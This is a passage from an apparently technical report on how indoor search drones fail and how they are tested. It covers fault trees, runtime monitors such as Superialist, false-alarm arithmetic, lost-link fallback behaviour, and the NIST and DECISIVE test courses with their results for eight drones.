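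The R10's position and obstacle estimates can also fail together because they share hardware. Both come from the navigation cameras, which depend on the drone's lamps in a dark room. One failure can cause another. If the position estimate jumps, the software puts new obstacles in the wrong place on the map and records the wrong room as searched.

Engineers trace such links with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident through AND gates (all the causes are needed) and OR gates (any one is enough). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built one for a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian. They list the car's speed as a condition that affects pedestrian detection, braking and the collision itself. Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate as if these events were independent would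 understate the danger of driving fast.

### What monitors measure and what they miss

The simplest monitors check sensor health, such as whether images arrive on time, how bright they are, how many features VIO is tracking and whether the accelerometer has reached its limit. Skydio tells pilots of the X10, a larger drone than the R10, to watch an indicator of VIO health on the controller. Health checks can catch a covered lens, a frozen computer or a dark room, but not a mirror, because the image of it can be sharp and well lit.

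A second approach compares two estimates of the same quantity. If the position estimates from VIO and lidar have standard deviations of 10 and 20 centimetres, their difference should have a standard deviation of √(10² + 20²), or about 22 centimetres. A difference of 70 centimetres is more than three times that, so at least one estimate is probably wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, although a third sensor may. It also misses errors that both sensors share, such as the false room that cameras and lidar both measure behind a mirror. Comparing two outputs of one network is even less reliable. In the dark recordings described earlier, MASt3R-SLAM's agreement score was as high for pure noise as for real images.

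Model uncertainty measures how much doubt there is about a network's output. Developers can estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ, or by using a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters are probability distributions instead of single numbers. Part of the uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the scene, and part from gaps in the training data, but only the second part shrinks with more training. Networks trained on the same pictures can all make the same mistake with high confidence. When a drone is searching for people, a person it misses usually has no detection box, so there is no score to mark as uncertain.

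Out-of-distribution tests measure how much the sensor data differ from the training data. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If developers train it only on normal data, it reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. But an ordinary bedroom with someone under the blanket would not trigger the alarm, even if the detector missed the person. Strange wallpaper may trigger it without affecting the detector's accuracy.

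Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's monitor also measures operating conditions such as light, fog and speed. It combines these with the uncertainties of the model and its training data in a network of conditional probabilities to calculate a confidence score for a car's object detector. A drone could use a single reading of darkness to lower its confidence in every function that needs light, which would directly address common-cause failure. The method cannot account for conditions that are missing from the network or that the drone has no sensor for, such as dust, which few drones measure.

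The limits for each condition also need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined theirs automatically using simulated drives. For fast driving in heavy rain, one pair of the resulting rules accepts visibility below about 2.6 kilometres and rejects anything clearer. That makes no physical sense, and an engineer would have to correct it before a car or drone acted on it.

### A monitor tested on 731 simulated flights

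Researchers have tested many monitors only on faults they injected, such as false sensor readings. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) provoked failures by making the course difficult. They used PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with its camera-based obstacle avoidance. In each search, a program kept one box fixed in a simulator and moved, turned and resized another to find arrangements that caused problems for the drone. The searches produced about 5,000 flights. The researchers chose 189 of these for testing and others for training, then added 542 test flights from an earlier study.

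Three of the researchers looked at plots of every test flight and labelled each flight by majority vote. They labelled a flight "unsafe" if the drone came within a metre of a box, or within three metres on a path that risked a collision. They labelled it "uncertain" if the drone moved erratically, as if unable to settle on a route.

The monitor, called Superialist, is an autoencoder whose only input is the heading commands from the avoidance software. The simulated drone had a single forward-facing camera and tended to turn back and forth when it could not find a path. Superialist averages the reconstruction error over four overlapping five-second windows of headings, so each alarm is based on 12.5 seconds of flight.

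| Result | New courses (189 flights) | Earlier study's courses (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights with no clear uncertainty | 9 (36%) | 15 (11%) |
| Uncertain flights that set off an alarm | 27 of 32 (84%) | 155 of 166 (93%) |
| Unsafe flights that set off an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights that set off an alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
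| Alarms that were on unsafe flights | 13 of 30 (43%) | 120 of 162 (74%) |

Superialist was good at detecting erratic flight, but erratic flight is an imperfect sign of danger. Even a perfect detector of uncertainty would have missed nine of the 25 unsafe flights on the new courses.

On average, the first alarm came 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of a box on the new courses, and 42 seconds before on the others. The drone was only about 3.5 metres from the boxes when the alarm came, so it approached at an average of about 5 centimetres a second. The warning was long because the drone hesitated in front of the obstacle. A drone that has not detected a glass door flies towards it without hesitating, so this monitor would have no hesitation to detect.

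The flights are also less varied than their number suggests, because they cover only 74 courses, each flown about ten times. All the courses had stationary boxes and no wind. Khatiri and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real flights, and suggest combining their monitor with information from inside the avoidance software.

### Why most alarms can be false

Superialist raised an alarm on 10 per cent of safe flights in both sets, but 74 per cent of its alarms were correct in the first set and 43 per cent on the new courses. The share was lower on the new courses because they produced fewer unsafe flights and Superialist missed more of them. Unsafe flights should be rarer still on ordinary missions, which are not designed to cause danger.

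If *p* is the share of moments that are unsafe, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

A monitor that checks once a second makes 1,000 checks in a flight of nearly 17 minutes. If 2 per cent of moments are unsafe, 20 checks fall at unsafe moments and 980 at safe ones. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the monitor raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alarms are correct. The arithmetic is the same as for the weapon labels in the previous section, but here the false alarms interrupt the flight about once every 20 seconds.

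Improving the monitor's sensitivity would barely help, because even if it caught every unsafe moment, only 29 per cent of its alarms would be right. For 90 per cent of alarms to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 2 of the 933 seconds without an alarm are unsafe, so the risk during those seconds is about a tenth of the original.

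A monitor whose alarms are usually false can still be useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. With 27 per cent of alarms correct, there are 2.7 false alarms for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents after a correct alarm is more than 2.7 times the harm it causes after a false one. Slowing down for a few seconds probably meets that test, but landing in the middle of a search may not.

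### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor can also trigger a change of controller, which is called run-time assurance. A complex controller, perhaps with learned parts, flies the drone while the monitor checks that the drone stays within a safe boundary. If the drone reaches the boundary, a switch gives control to a much simpler controller that may only be able to brake and hold position. Engineers can test the simple controller and the switch thoroughly, and sometimes prove mathematically that they work, so they don't need to prove that the complex controller never makes a mistake.

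The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent a collision. The drone in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 1.03 metres to stop from 2 metres a second. If the monitor checks the boundary every 0.1 seconds, the drone can travel another 20 centimetres between checks, so the boundary must be at least 1.23 metres from an obstacle ahead. At 1 metre a second, this minimum distance falls to 56 centimetres. In a furnished room, the complex controller has to fly the drone slowly, or control will keep switching to the simple one.

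This protection depends on measuring the distance correctly. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's example, a parking car's emergency brake acts when the object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance, so the car won't brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. A drone's simple controller would likewise fail at a glass door if it relied on the same depth estimate as the complex controller. The simple controller needs a separate sensor that fails for different reasons, such as ultrasound or the touch feelers described earlier.

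### Hovering, landing and retreating

A drone can fall back on hovering in place only if it can measure its own movement. Outdoors, if the X10 loses either VIO or satellite positioning, it can continue with the other. Indoors there is no satellite positioning, so losing VIO puts the drone into Attitude Mode. According to Skydio, the X10 then uses a barometer to hold its height, but it does not brake or hold position when the pilot releases the sticks.

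If the drone was moving at 1 metre a second, it keeps moving. Even from a standstill, a tilt error of 1 degree accelerates it sideways at 9.8 × tan 1°, or 0.17 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, it drifts 1 metre in 3.4 seconds. By default the X10 starts an emergency landing after five seconds without stick input, by which time it could have drifted 2.1 metres, far enough to reach a wall in many rooms.

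Landing stops the drift, but the drone may come down on a person or a staircase. The X10 normally uses its cameras to look for a safe landing place, but those cameras may have just failed. Its obstacle avoidance is also off during landing. If the drone lands on the floor behind a bed, it can show the team very little.

Retreating works well if only the radio link has failed. If the position estimate is wrong, the drone may fly off its intended route and hit a door frame. Someone may also have shut a door behind it.

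Default settings can make a retreat impossible. The Skydio X10 begins to return ten seconds after losing the link. Skydio gives the default return height as 61 metres and the speed as 16 metres a second, which suits open ground. The option to retrace the outbound path is off by default. If a pilot flies an X10 indoors without changing these settings, its return route leads through the ceiling. Obstacle avoidance should prevent a collision, but it doesn't bring the drone back to the door.

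The best fallback depends on what has failed. If the drone loses radio but still has a reliable position estimate, it should usually retrace its route. If it loses its position estimate but still has radio, a skilled pilot may be able to steer it out by video. If it loses both, landing in place may be the only choice, and the X10 does this if it loses the link in Attitude Mode. If only person detection has failed, the drone can keep flying, but the software has to mark the room as not fully searched.

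According to Skydio's *Drone as First Responder RPIC Reference Card*, a checklist for police pilots, a pilot holding the X10's controller can take over during an emergency landing in Attitude Mode, but one flying the drone remotely through Skydio's web software cannot.

### What eight drones did when the radio link failed

Buildings block radio signals. In 2022, Norton and colleagues tested how far eight drones could communicate inside their laboratory at Lowell. The seven they flew stayed under control with two to five walls between drone and operator. Five of the seven could not be controlled through more than one concrete floor.

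The team's own radios can also break the link. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026), using a high-powered handheld radio within 12 inches of an X10 controller can disable the controller and start an automatic return. Police officers often wear such radios on their chests, close to where a pilot would hold the controller.

The Lowell researchers also recorded how each drone responded when it lost the link.

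| Response in 2022 | Drones | Risk indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Lands | Flyability Elios 2, Lumenier Nighthawk V3, Parrot ANAFI USA, Skydio X2D, Vantage Vesper | The team may have to retrieve it |
| Returns home or lands | FLIR Black Hornet | The route back may be blocked |
| Continues the last command until the link returns | Cleo Dronut (prototype) | It may fly deeper into the building |
| Sounds an SOS and drifts until it comes down | Teal Golden Eagle | It may drift into people or obstacles |

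A partial loss of the link can be worse than a complete one. When the researchers jammed the Vesper's signal as it hovered, only a few of the pilot's commands got through. The drone got stuck climbing, veered left and then right, hit a wall and broke apart. When the link failed completely, the drone landed, but the commands still arriving during the jamming may have prevented it from doing so.

Only four of the eight controllers alerted the pilot when the link was weakening. The Nighthawk, Golden Eagle and Vesper displayed a lost-link message only after the link had come back. The Nighthawk also listed critical alerts in a text log that the pilot could not see during flight.

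These results describe the drones as they were in 2022, and Norton and colleagues warn that updates may change them. According to Skydio's current instructions for the X2 series, the drone returns after losing its link, using vision if it has no satellite signal. If the pilot has switched the return off, Skydio says the drone hovers until its battery is low and then lands. Neither behavior matches the immediate landing in the survey. A software update or the researchers' settings could explain the difference.

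### Flying in the dark, then and now

According to the same survey, the X2D's night mode turned obstacle avoidance off, and the drone could switch to this mode automatically. The X2D's user guide lists a setting called "GPS Night Flight" (Skydio, 2021), which suggests that the drone relied on GPS in the dark because its cameras could no longer estimate its position or detect obstacles. In a dark building, it would have had neither camera estimates nor GPS. The survey also reports that when the drone lost GPS in its GPS flight mode, it landed or stopped its motors.

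The X10 can avoid obstacles in the dark if it carries NightSense, an attachment with visible or infrared lights. According to Skydio's night-flying instructions, avoidance is active when these lights are on, and the top speed is 8 metres a second. When they are off in low light, avoidance is disabled but the permitted speed rises to 20 metres a second. The higher limit may make sense high above a field, but indoors one failed or forgotten lamp can remove both obstacle avoidance and the position estimate without lowering the speed limit.

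Lighting only part of the area can also cause problems. In its July 2026 manual for the X10, Skydio (2026) warns pilots not to light the launch area with car headlights at night, because the drone can misjudge the light level and suddenly switch to Attitude Mode after launch. A police team outside a dark house could easily do this without thinking about the drone. Skydio also advises against flying in heavy dust, but the manual's safety pages give no specific limit.

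### The pilot as the last check

Manufacturers often leave the final check to the pilot. Studies of automation in aviation and industry have long found that people start to ignore an alarm that is usually false, and stop checking for themselves when automation is usually right. A drone pilot could do both in one mission, dismissing the monitor's alarms while trusting the person detector without checking it.

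The second problem can erase most of the benefit of two checks. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of the people in view, and a pilot watching the same video would independently find 80 per cent. Together they find 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98 per cent. If the pilot looks only at the boxes the software draws, the two together find at most 90 per cent. If the pilot watches the rest of the picture less closely and finds only 30 per cent of the people the software misses, the total is 93 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and even the 98 per cent is optimistic, because someone in a dark corner is hard for both the pilot and the software to see.

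Alarms become harder to handle if one pilot supervises several drones. Khatiri and colleagues note that US regulators have allowed one pilot to supervise up to 20 delivery drones at once. With the monitor in the earlier example, 20 drones would produce about one false alarm every second, too many for any pilot to investigate.

A pilot who takes over also has to work with delayed video. Norton and colleagues measured the delay by pointing each drone's camera at a stopwatch and filming the controller's screen next to a second, synchronised stopwatch. At close range, the delay was between 0.18 and 0.4 seconds. On four of the seven drones measured, it changed little for as long as video arrived, so a growing delay would not have warned the pilot that the video was about to cut out. On the other three, it rose sharply at one position: on the X2D from 0.18 seconds through four walls to almost 8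 seconds through five, on the Golden Eagle from 0.4 to 2.2 seconds with a second concrete floor, and on the Black Hornet from 0.3 to 2.5 seconds with a third.

A drone flying at 1 metre a second is 18 centimetres ahead of its position on the screen if the video is delayed by 0.18 seconds, and 8 metres ahead, perhaps in another room, if the delay is 8 seconds. The researchers measured the delay but not how well pilots flew with it. Even a moderate delay matters in Attitude Mode, because the pilot has to notice drift before correcting it. With the 1-degree tilt error from earlier, a drone starting from rest would drift 41 centimetres during a 2.2-second delay before the pilot saw it move. Pilots cannot tell an old picture of an empty corridor from a current one, but a time stamp on each image would let the controller measure the delay and warn them.

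## Testing single abilities with datasets, simulation and standard courses

A developer can start measuring how often a drone's perception fails by running the software on recorded sensor data, which is inexpensive and endangers nobody. Simulated flights are more realistic because the drone's decisions change what its sensors measure next. Physical courses with real doors, corridors and stairs are even more realistic, but each run takes time and may break an aircraft. All three tests usually measure one ability at a time, such as detecting people or getting through a doorway.

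### Splitting a dataset by building

Developers divide labelled recordings into a training set, used to fit the network, and a test set, used to measure its performance. The simplest method assigns each image to a set at random. With drone video this gives misleading results, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. A drone that flies at half a metre a second and takes ten images a second moves 5 centimetres between images. If a random split puts an image in the test set, the images just before and after it are probably in the training set.

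If a developer films 50 houses, keeps 200 images of each and randomly sets aside a fifth of all the images for testing, every house in the test set will almost certainly appear in the training data too. The network can then score well by memorising that a particular green sofa has someone on it, without learning what a person on a sofa looks like. If it finds 95 per cent of people in familiar houses and 70 per cent in new ones, this test will give a result of about 95 per cent. A police team should expect 70 per cent, because it will almost always search a new house.

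To measure the lower figure, the developer has to assign whole houses to either training or testing, for example 40 for training and ten for testing. The test set still contains 2,000 images, but one unusual house can now shift the result. If the detector finds 80 per cent of people in nine houses and 20 per cent in the tenth, the average is 74 per cent. Publishing a result for each house would reveal the poor result in the tenth. The developer can also repeat the procedure five times, setting aside a different ten houses each time, so that every house is used for testing once.

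Volunteers should also be split between the training and test sets, because if the same dozen people wear the same clothes in every house, the network may learn to recognise the clothes. Developers need a third group of houses for choosing a detection threshold and deciding when to stop training. If they use the test houses for these choices, the test result will again overstate the network's performance.

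Recent studies vary in how well they separate training and test data. Of the person-detection studies described earlier, Kramer and colleagues probably tested on rooms that also appeared in their training clips, while Venkat and Anjali tested at new locations and found extra false alarms there. A random split of images from the original location would not have revealed these false alarms.

Recordings also cannot show what the drone would have seen on a different path, however the data are split. If the recorded drone went right around a chair, the images still show that path even when the avoidance software being tested would have steered left. Developers can therefore use recordings to test a detector or a position estimate, but they need a simulator or a real flight to test whether the drone avoids the chair.

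### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator calculates what the sensors would measure, passes this to the flight software and moves a virtual drone in response. In software-in-the-loop testing, the flight software runs on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, it runs on the drone's own flight computer. This setup can expose timing faults such as the one-second freezes that Shield AI found on the Nova 2.

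Trying obstacle layouts at random is a slow way to find failures. If one layout in 1,000 makes the drone crash, a developer needs 693 random attempts for an even chance of finding one. An automated search is faster because it is guided by near misses. The program describes each layout by a few numbers, such as the position, size and rotation of every box. It simulates a flight and records how close the drone came to an obstacle. Then it changes the numbers slightly, simulates another flight, and keeps the changes that brought the drone closer. An evolutionary search does this with a whole group of layouts, discarding the easy ones and producing new variants of the hard ones.

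Khatiri and colleagues used evolutionary search to generate flights for testing Superialist, the monitor described earlier. They show four flights through layouts that differ only slightly in the position of one box. Two flights were safe, one came too close to the boxes and one ended in a crash. An engineer placing the boxes by hand could easily have tried only a safe layout and missed the failures.

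The drone can also fly safely through a layout in one run and crash in the next, because the sensors, the path planning and the simulator all involve some randomness. If a layout causes a crash in three runs out of ten, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem. This is a particular risk after a software update, when a developer may rerun an old failure once, see the drone succeed and conclude that the update fixed it.

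The program also needs a definition of failure, and one that works outdoors may not work in a house. Khatiri and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that the drone should stay at least 1.5 metres from obstacles. Under that rule, flying through any doorway would count as a failure, because a drone in the middle of a 91-centimetre doorway is about 46 centimetres from the frame. An indoor search could instead define failure as contact, or as any approach closer than the margin the manufacturer promises, such as the R10's 20 centimetres.

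A search finds weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they will matter, because the program picks layouts for their difficulty. The search may also find failures that exist only in the simulator, such as a crash into a box whose simulated surface is smoother than any real one. Developers therefore need to reproduce the important failures with a real drone.

These simulated flights also left out much of what makes a house difficult to fly in. The drone calculated its position from GPS and other sensors, and the only obstacles were boxes. An indoor search would have to generate camera images realistic enough for visual-inertial odometry to drift. It would also have to vary the lamps, wall texture, and the positions of glass doors and wires.

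### Measuring the gap between simulated and real sensors

A simulator can predict failures only if its sensors fail in the same way as real ones. A simple simulated depth camera returns the correct distance for every pixel, so it does not reproduce the errors that real stereo cameras make on blank walls.

Developers can measure this gap by copying a real room into the simulator and placing the real and simulated cameras at the same points. For each material and distance, they compare the share of pixels without a reading, the average error and the spread of errors. Suppose both cameras are wrong by about 3 centimetres on a painted wall two metres away, but on a window the real camera gives no reading for 60 per cent of pixels and the simulated one for only 5 per cent. Developers could then use this simulator to test flights past painted walls but not past windows.

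Two images can have similar measurements and still affect a detector differently, so developers should also run the same perception software on both and compare its output. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkness tests illustrate the problem, although they used altered photographs rather than simulated scenes. Retraining improved results on the altered photographs, but tests on real night images showed that the improvement did not carry over to actual darkness.

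The third comparison is between whole flights. Suppose a drone completes 19 of 20 simulated runs and 18 of 20 real ones on a course with boxes. On a course with a glass partition, it completes 19 of 20 simulated runs but only 8 of 20 real ones. The simulator is accurate for boxes but nearly useless for glass. A reader who saw only the combined success rates, 95 per cent in the simulator and 65 per cent in reality, could wrongly conclude that it is always somewhat optimistic.

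The gap between simulation and reality can be small when the physics is easy to simulate. AsterNav's depth network was trained only on synthetic images but worked in real flights, probably because the blur it measures follows from the optics of the lens. The appearance of a furnished bedroom is much harder to simulate.

### The NIST and ASTM lanes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops physical test courses for rescue and police robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International turns them into formal standards. NIST's *2021.10 UTAC Conference, Guardian Centers, Perry, GA* describes an October 2021 event, with more than 120 participants, that validated 20 test methods for drones and their pilots.

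The most relevant course for indoor drones is the confined lane, in which the pilot inspects objects from one metre away. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2022) shows one at a police training centre. That lane is 7.5 metres long, has no satellite positioning and is darker than 1 lux, the light a candle casts on a surface one metre away.

The lane uses pairs of one-litre buckets, mounted a metre apart. One bucket faces straight out, and the other is angled at 45 degrees towards the space in front of the first. Each has a coloured ring inside that appears complete only when the camera looks straight in. The pilot can line up with both buckets at once only where the two lines of sight cross. Because of the 45-degree angle, that point is one metre from the first bucket, the same as the distance between the buckets. The pilot can therefore find the right distance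 without a tracking system.

Each lane has four such positions. The pilot flies through them in order, backs up to the first, and goes forward again, for ten stops and 20 buckets. The five layouts get harder, from landing in view of a target to flying around a post. NIST gives typical time limits of five minutes for manoeuvring alone and ten minutes if the pilot also has to read the targets.

The targets are Landolt Cs, the broken rings that opticians use in eye tests. Several rings sit one inside another, each 40 per cent of the size of the ring around it. The gap in each ring points in one of eight directions, which the pilot has to name, so a guess is right one time in eight. The smallest gap that counts is 1 millimetre wide. For the camera in the earlier examples, with a focal length of 400 pixels, one pixel covers 2.5 millimetres at one metre, so the pilot could not read this gap at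 that distance without zoom or a sharper camera.

Each stop is worth up to ten points. The pilot gets five points for a picture that shows the complete alignment ring, or one point if part of the ring is missing, plus one point for each of five gaps read correctly. A perfect trial scores 100. Some buckets are black and others are white, so the pilot has to adjust the exposure.

This score measures the camera, lamps, screen and pilot together. It does not measure a person detector, because a human reads the targets. A drone without a detector could score 100. The score is also a poor measure of drift, because the pilot corrects the drone's position by looking at the buckets.

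Any contact with the apparatus ends the trial. NIST tells pilots to practise until they complete trials routinely, and to score only complete trials. Two drones could therefore both score 95, even if one had hit something in half its attempts. A buyer should ask how many trials ended early.

NIST tests pilots for a night-flying credential with the lights off but the buckets lit to help them position the drone. The lit buckets may also give the drone's cameras features to track that would be missing in a dark bedroom. A score from a lane with lit buckets is therefore weaker evidence of how the drone will perform in a dark house than a score from a completely dark lane.

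### How the Lowell methods test doors, corridors and stairs

The University of Massachusetts Lowell designed a broader set of tests for the US Army under a programme called DECISIVE. Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook*, limit the tests to drones that can fly without GPS and are no more than 91 centimetres wide, so that they could fit through a typical door. Testers can use real buildings or build the spaces from wood or shipping containers. The handbook specifies these dimensions:

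| Space | Width | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 91–183 cm | At least 2 m high, up to 20 cm deep |
| Window | 30–122 cm | 30–122 cm high, up to 20 cm deep |
| Manhole | 46–122 cm across | Up to 20 cm deep |
| Hallway | 91–183 cm | At least 2 m high and 6 m long |
| Tunnel | 91–183 cm | 91–183 cm high, at least 6 m long |
| Stairwell | 91–183 cm | At least 2.4 m high and 6 m long, sloping at 30–45 degrees |
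| Vertical shaft | 91–183 cm | Square, at least 6 m tall |

In each trial, the drone flies through the space once, starting from a point where it cannot fly straight in. It may touch the walls, and the trial fails only if the drone crashes and needs a person's help to resume flight. A caged drone like the LEMUR 2 could therefore succeed after a bump that would have ended a NIST trial, so success rates from the two programmes are not comparable.

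The handbook calls the test elemental navigation if the operator follows the drone and keeps it in sight, and operational navigation if the operator stays at the launch point. Only operational navigation includes the weak radio signals and limited view of a real search.

The testers also record conditions that affect perception. They note any wall within 20 centimetres of an opening, because it disturbs the airflow and may lead the avoidance software to reject the gap. They classify light as "lighted" at 100 lux or more and "dark" below 1 lux. A room with the curtains drawn may fall between these levels, and the handbook has no category for it. They describe surfaces with terms such as "drywall" or "concrete". These terms are only a rough guide to how well visual-inertial odometry will work, since a bare drywall corridor can differ greatly from one covered in posters.

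To test obstacle avoidance, the team starts the drone at least 1.5 metres from a wall, a plastic mesh, a chain-link fence or a door and commands it to fly into the obstacle. The drone approaches the wall, mesh and fence in five ways: head-on, sideways from the left and right, and at 45 degrees on each side. It approaches the door head-on when the door is closed, half open and fully open. The team repeats each approach five times and measures collisions, the smallest distance to the obstacle and how hard the drone brakes.

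The handbook distinguishes a drone that tries to avoid the obstacle but hits it from one that never reacts. This helps developers because the first result suggests late detection or poor control, while the second suggests that perception missed the obstacle. However, the recommended speed for drones under manual control is only 0.5 metres a second. With the latency and braking in the earlier stopping-distance example, a drone would stop within 13 centimetres at that speed, compared with 90 centimetres at 2 metres a second. A drone that passes the slow test may still crash at its normal speed. Testers may add other obstacles, but the handbook's own list does not include glass or wires.

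### What the 2022 drones could do

In the first phase of DECISIVE, Norton and colleagues ran over 230 tests using 20 test methods on eight drones, at their laboratory and at a military training site. The results describe those drone models as they were in 2022.

Seven of the eight drones completed every recorded passage through a well-lit doorway 91 centimetres wide. The team left out the eighth, the Teal Golden Eagle, because it was unstable indoors. There was no dedicated doorway test, so the team used passages made during other tests, together with flights through smaller windows. The report does not give the number of passages. All eight drones had initially been described as able to fly without GPS and fit through a typical door, so a buyer who reads only that seven out of seven succeeded would not learn that one was unstable indoors.

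The differences between the drones were clearer on the harder courses. The table shows the share of attempts each drone completed. An asterisk means the operator could follow the drone, and a dash means there is no result.

| Drone | Window, 89 cm square | Prison corridor, 46 m | Stairs | Up a 6 m shaft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyability Elios 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cleo Dronut | 100%* | 100% | 100%* | 100% |
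| FLIR Black Hornet | 100%* | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Parrot ANAFI USA | 33%* | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lumenier Nighthawk V3 | – | 100% | – | 0% |
| Vantage Vesper | 100%* | 25% | 100%* | – |
| Skydio X2D, joystick | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| Skydio X2D, visual waypoints | – | 25% | – | – |
| Teal Golden Eagle | – | – | 0%* | – |

The two X2D rows are the most informative about autonomy. With a joystick, the pilot completed the prison corridor every time. When the pilot instead marked destinations on the touch screen and let the drone fly to them, only 25 per cent of attempts succeeded. The aircraft and corridor were the same, so the difference comes from the control method. Norton and colleagues do not explain the failures. Blank drywall and uneven light, which ranged from 5 to 200 lux, may have contributed.

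Despite this result, the report lists the X2D among the best drones in hallways, a label for drones that completed all their operational hallway tests. The X2D met that standard only under joystick control. The summary could easily mislead a buyer who wanted a drone to search a building autonomously.

Some courses were also easier than the handbook specifies. The prison corridor and the stairs were 2.4 metres wide, well above the 1.83-metre limit. The rooms at the ends of the prison corridor, which the report labels dark, measured 1 to 10 lux, and the rooms next to the shaft measured "less than 100". Tests in these rooms do not show that a drone can fly in near-total darkness, which the handbook defines as below 1 lux.

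In another set of tests, pilots flew seven drones along marked paths while an external system tracked them. The average deviation ranged from 10 centimetres for the Elios 2 to 15 for the X2D. These figures depend on the pilot's skill as well as the drone's stability. For a square course, the table lists identical average deviations for all seven drones, 22.8 centimetres in one direction and 1.3 in the other. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, and it affects every drone's overall average.

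### Why there are no avoidance results

The first phase produced no results for obstacle avoidance. Norton and colleagues explain that several of the drones could not reliably avoid obstacles indoors, and that the aircraft were too fragile to risk in failed tests.

The size of the test programme makes this decision understandable. The handbook has 18 combinations of obstacle and approach across the four obstacles, and five runs of each make 90 flights per drone. A drone that avoided the obstacle in 95 per cent of flights would still be expected to hit it four or five times. Five of the eight drones had no protective hardware and could not withstand a collision, so a single failure might have ended their testing.

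This gap is evidence about the drones, because the testers did not trust several of them to avoid a wall. It also shows how a benchmark can mislead, because if testers measure avoidance only on drones they expect to succeed, or that can survive failure, the published success rates will be higher than the rate for all the drones on the market.

Testers could collect some of the missing data more cheaply. They could carry a drone towards an obstacle with its propellers off and record when its software reports the obstacle. This would measure detection without risking the aircraft. Mandaokar and Rinner similarly began by throwing balls at a stationary drone. Carrying the drone would not reproduce vibration or show whether it could stop, so testers could also fly it at foam panels or paper stretched over a frame. These materials may look like a wall to a camera but reflect ultrasound and radar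 differently from a wall, so the results would apply only to some sensors.

### What happened when the drones did collide

Norton and colleagues measured how well the three drones with protective hardware survived collisions, rather than how well they avoided them. Each drone had 90 planned runs against the wall, fence, mesh and door. The totals below come from counting the individual results they list.

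| Result | Elios 2 | Dronut | Vesper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept flying | 90 | 72 | 44 |
| Stopped or landed safely, then could fly again | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Landed but could not resume flight unaided | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Failed to land safely, for example by tipping over | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Suffered structural damage | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Team abandoned the run | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The Elios 2, which flies inside a spherical cage, kept flying after all 90 runs. The Dronut had most trouble with closed or half-open doors, where it did not keep flying in any of ten runs. In all five of its head-on flights into the wall, it landed and could not continue. The Vesper's propeller guards were not enough to protect it from side impacts, and firmware problems kept the team from testing it in some conditions.

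The result for the Elios 2 is strong evidence that its cage works against these obstacles at the speeds tested, although five of the 90 runs were at an open door, where the drone may have touched little or nothing. The test does not show whether the position estimate was still correct after each impact. It also provides no evidence about injuries, because there was no one for the drone to hit.

The physical measurements from the collisions are less convincing than these categories. On average, the Elios 2's velocity changed by 1.66 metres a second within 0.3 seconds of impact, which requires an average deceleration of at least 5.5 metres per second squared, or 0.56 *g*. But the report's index of peak deceleration averages only about 0.06 *g* for the same drone, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. For one of the Dronut's wall tests, the report gives an average velocity change of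 10.5 metres a second, although the flying speed recommended in the handbook is about 0.5 metres a second. The categories don't depend on these measurements, because an observer can see whether a drone keeps flying.

### The second phase

The second phase, which Norton and colleagues published in January 2025, tested the same eight models outdoors in dense urban surroundings. The X2D's 41-metre error when returning without GPS was measured in this phase. In flights through narrow outdoor spaces, the X2D, the ANAFI USA and the Elios 2 completed every attempt. The Elios 2 had four collisions, and the other two had none.

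Two drones that had completed every attempt in the prison corridor did much worse outdoors. The Black Hornet completed 67 per cent of its attempts in a passage one metre wide, but only 33 per cent in passages two and three metres wide. The Dronut completed 33 per cent in the one-metre passage and none in the two-metre one. Wind may explain why both did worse than indoors. Their better results in the narrowest passage are odd, but the percentages are consistent with only three attempts per passage, in which case one more success would account for each drone's difference.

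Neither phase includes the R10, the X10 or the LEMUR 2, so a buyer cannot use the results to judge how well these newer drones fly. But the handbook is public, and a police force with some plywood, a plastic mesh and a length of fence could run the avoidance test on a current model. The force should add a glass panel and a wire, and repeat the approaches at the speed its pilots use indoors.

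## Testing whole missions in mock buildings, and what the results can show

A drone can pass separate tests of each ability and still report an occupied house as empty, because a search also depends on the crew's decisions, the radio link and how one failure leads to another. To measure all of this together, testers must have a crew use the drone to search a building where people are hiding, then compare the crew's report with where the people were. Few public tests come close to this.

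### DECISIVE's room-clearing test

The room-clearing test is the DECISIVE method most like a search. Norton and colleagues designed it to represent a visual check for people, hazards and ways in and out. The room is bare and measures between 2.4 and 3.7 metres in each direction. It contains 28 stickers with the same kind of broken rings that NIST uses. There are five stickers each on the floor, the ceiling and three of the walls, and three on the wall with the doorway. The gaps in the rings range from 0.5 to 20 millimetres.

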